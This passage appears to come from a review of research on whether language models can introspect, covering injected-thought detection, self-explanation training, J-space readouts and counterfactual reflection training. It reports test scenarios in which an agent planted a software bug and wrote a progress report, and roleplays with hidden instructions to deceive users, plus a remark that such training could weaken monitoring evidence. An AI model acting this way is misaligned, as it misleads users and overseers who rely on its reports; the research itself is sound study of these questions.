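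Injections also made Qwen agree with absurd claims. At one layer and strength, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In the small open models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" explained the entire effect.

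*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to this objection, though it is not an independent defence because Lindsey is a co-author. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the result and its negative in separate trials. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", the model should detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts.

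They also traced a circuit in which some later features make the model answer "no" by default, and features soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance by suppressing those later features. The circuit is missing from the base model. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction for refusals from Gemma raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse therefore seems to make it deny some disturbances it could otherwise report.

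Singh and colleagues raise an objection that finding this circuit doesn't resolve. In Lindsey's test, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model can pass just by detecting that something is odd. They added trials with no injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also classified many of these prompts as injections.

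That answer might be reasonable if the only alternative is that nothing happened, so the researchers also let the models choose manipulation through the text. With this option added, Llama did little better than guessing, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. Macar's circuit fits the sceptical interpretation quite well, since an anomaly detector would also respond to many kinds of disturbance. Some evidence suggests that models retain more than a general signal that something is odd. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept, stopped the injection and then asked about it. They recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was, slightly more than is needed to identify one of three equally likely options. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the concept's name more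 likely without the model recognising that anything had happened.

A general anomaly detector could still be useful as an alarm. But it might flag a strange, harmless prompt and miss a bad habit the model learned in training, because the habit would be normal for that model.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might get better reports by training models to give them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a model's computations in words, using existing interpretability methods to generate the correct answers. The questions covered what kind of text activates a feature, how patching an activation would change the output, and whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer. The model under study stayed fixed, and a trained copy explained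 it.

The table gives the share of explanations of Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

| Model giving the explanation | Patching an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference. Before it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened in about half of them.

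It is less clear whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. When models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers trained a map from the small model's activations to the larger model's. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than being the same model. Singh and colleagues argue that an advantage in self-explanation follows from the architecture, since a model can read vectors in its own format without translation, and isn't evidence of introspection.

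That argument doesn't cover the hint task, where the explainer reads only text. A copy of Qwen may do well there because it can predict Qwen's answers, as in Binder's experiment. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage with almost the same pair of models on different questions, so the benefit may depend heavily on the task.

Models need little data to learn to explain their own features. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71–89% of its final scores on tests of feature descriptions. The explanations are still predictions of what another method would find, and Li and colleagues advise checking them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

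### The Assistant's point of view

Macar's results suggest that the ability to detect injections comes from post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for other effects of post-training by comparing a finished Claude model with its base model on the same prompts.

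In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the finished model is still reading that sentence, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appear in its J-space. At the same word, the base model's readout is about pain. Both models give similar answers, but the base model tends to represent the Assistant's reaction only once the Assistant's turn begins.

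Post-training also adds signs of self-monitoring. When Claude plays a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often rank highly at the start of its turn, but neither does in the base model on the same transcripts.

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model argued for the forced option in 88% of cases. When they instead forced it to state a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for someone else, it defended the statement only 3% of the time. Someone who read only its answers could mistake the forced preferences for its own.

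A more speculative result comes from telling Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the finished model's readout on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought. But suppression failed on nearly every trial, leaving almost no successes to compare, so the words could be a response to the instruction itself.

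### Training what a model would say if interrupted

The J-space represents what a model is disposed to say, so Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that changing what the model would say if asked to reflect might also change how it reasons when nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected 10,000 partly finished tasks, each stopped at a random turn. After the last message, they added a request to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and a reply applying ethical principles to the task. Haiku had written these replies with the help of excerpts from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers removed the excerpts from the training examples and trained Haiku only on the replies, not on the earlier actions.

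The researchers tested Haiku without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Haiku had to write a progress report. The other test used 100 roleplays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a law firm's fees. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers repeated both tests after removing the J-lens directions for the ethical and reflective words that training had strengthened most.

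| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Planted bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing these directions eliminated most of the improvement on the planted bugs and left the original model's score unchanged, which is good evidence that the training worked through those concepts. On the hidden instructions, removing the directions made both versions less honest. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement seems to have another cause.

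The method may let developers improve a model's conduct without demonstrating the right action in every situation. It could also complicate monitoring, because if training has made "honest" and "ethical" appear routinely in a model's J-space, finding them there is weaker evidence that the model is behaving honestly.

### A self-model that nobody designed

Standard models seem to acquire parts of a self-model without a dedicated component or a self-prediction objective. When Claude concentrates on citrus fruit while copying a sentence, "thinking" and "focused" appear in earlier layers than "orange". Gurnee and colleagues note that this fits attention schema theory. A fair test of an explicit self-model therefore has to compare it with an ordinary transformer that has had the same post-training.

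What a model can report also depends on what reaches its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. As in their tests of two-step reasoning, they swapped either the J-space part of the item's vector or the remainder for another item's. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and on 5% when they swapped the remainder. In a version of the injected-thought test, disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them.

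Routine processing can affect a model's behaviour without reaching the J-space, so the model could give a sincere but incomplete account of itself. When it denies having some state, the state may be absent, the model may lack access to it, or training may have taught it to deny such things. A developer can't tell which from the denial alone. A claim to have detected something can also be a guess. When the researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to say that it had detected an injection that never happened, it was most likely to name "elephant" as the concept.

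Developers can estimate how far to trust a model's reports by planting states in that model and counting how often it describes them correctly. A J-lens reading is a useful but limited check on an individual report, because the reading and the report both depend on the J-space and could miss the same thing. Tracing or intervening on the computation outside the J-space would be a more independent test.
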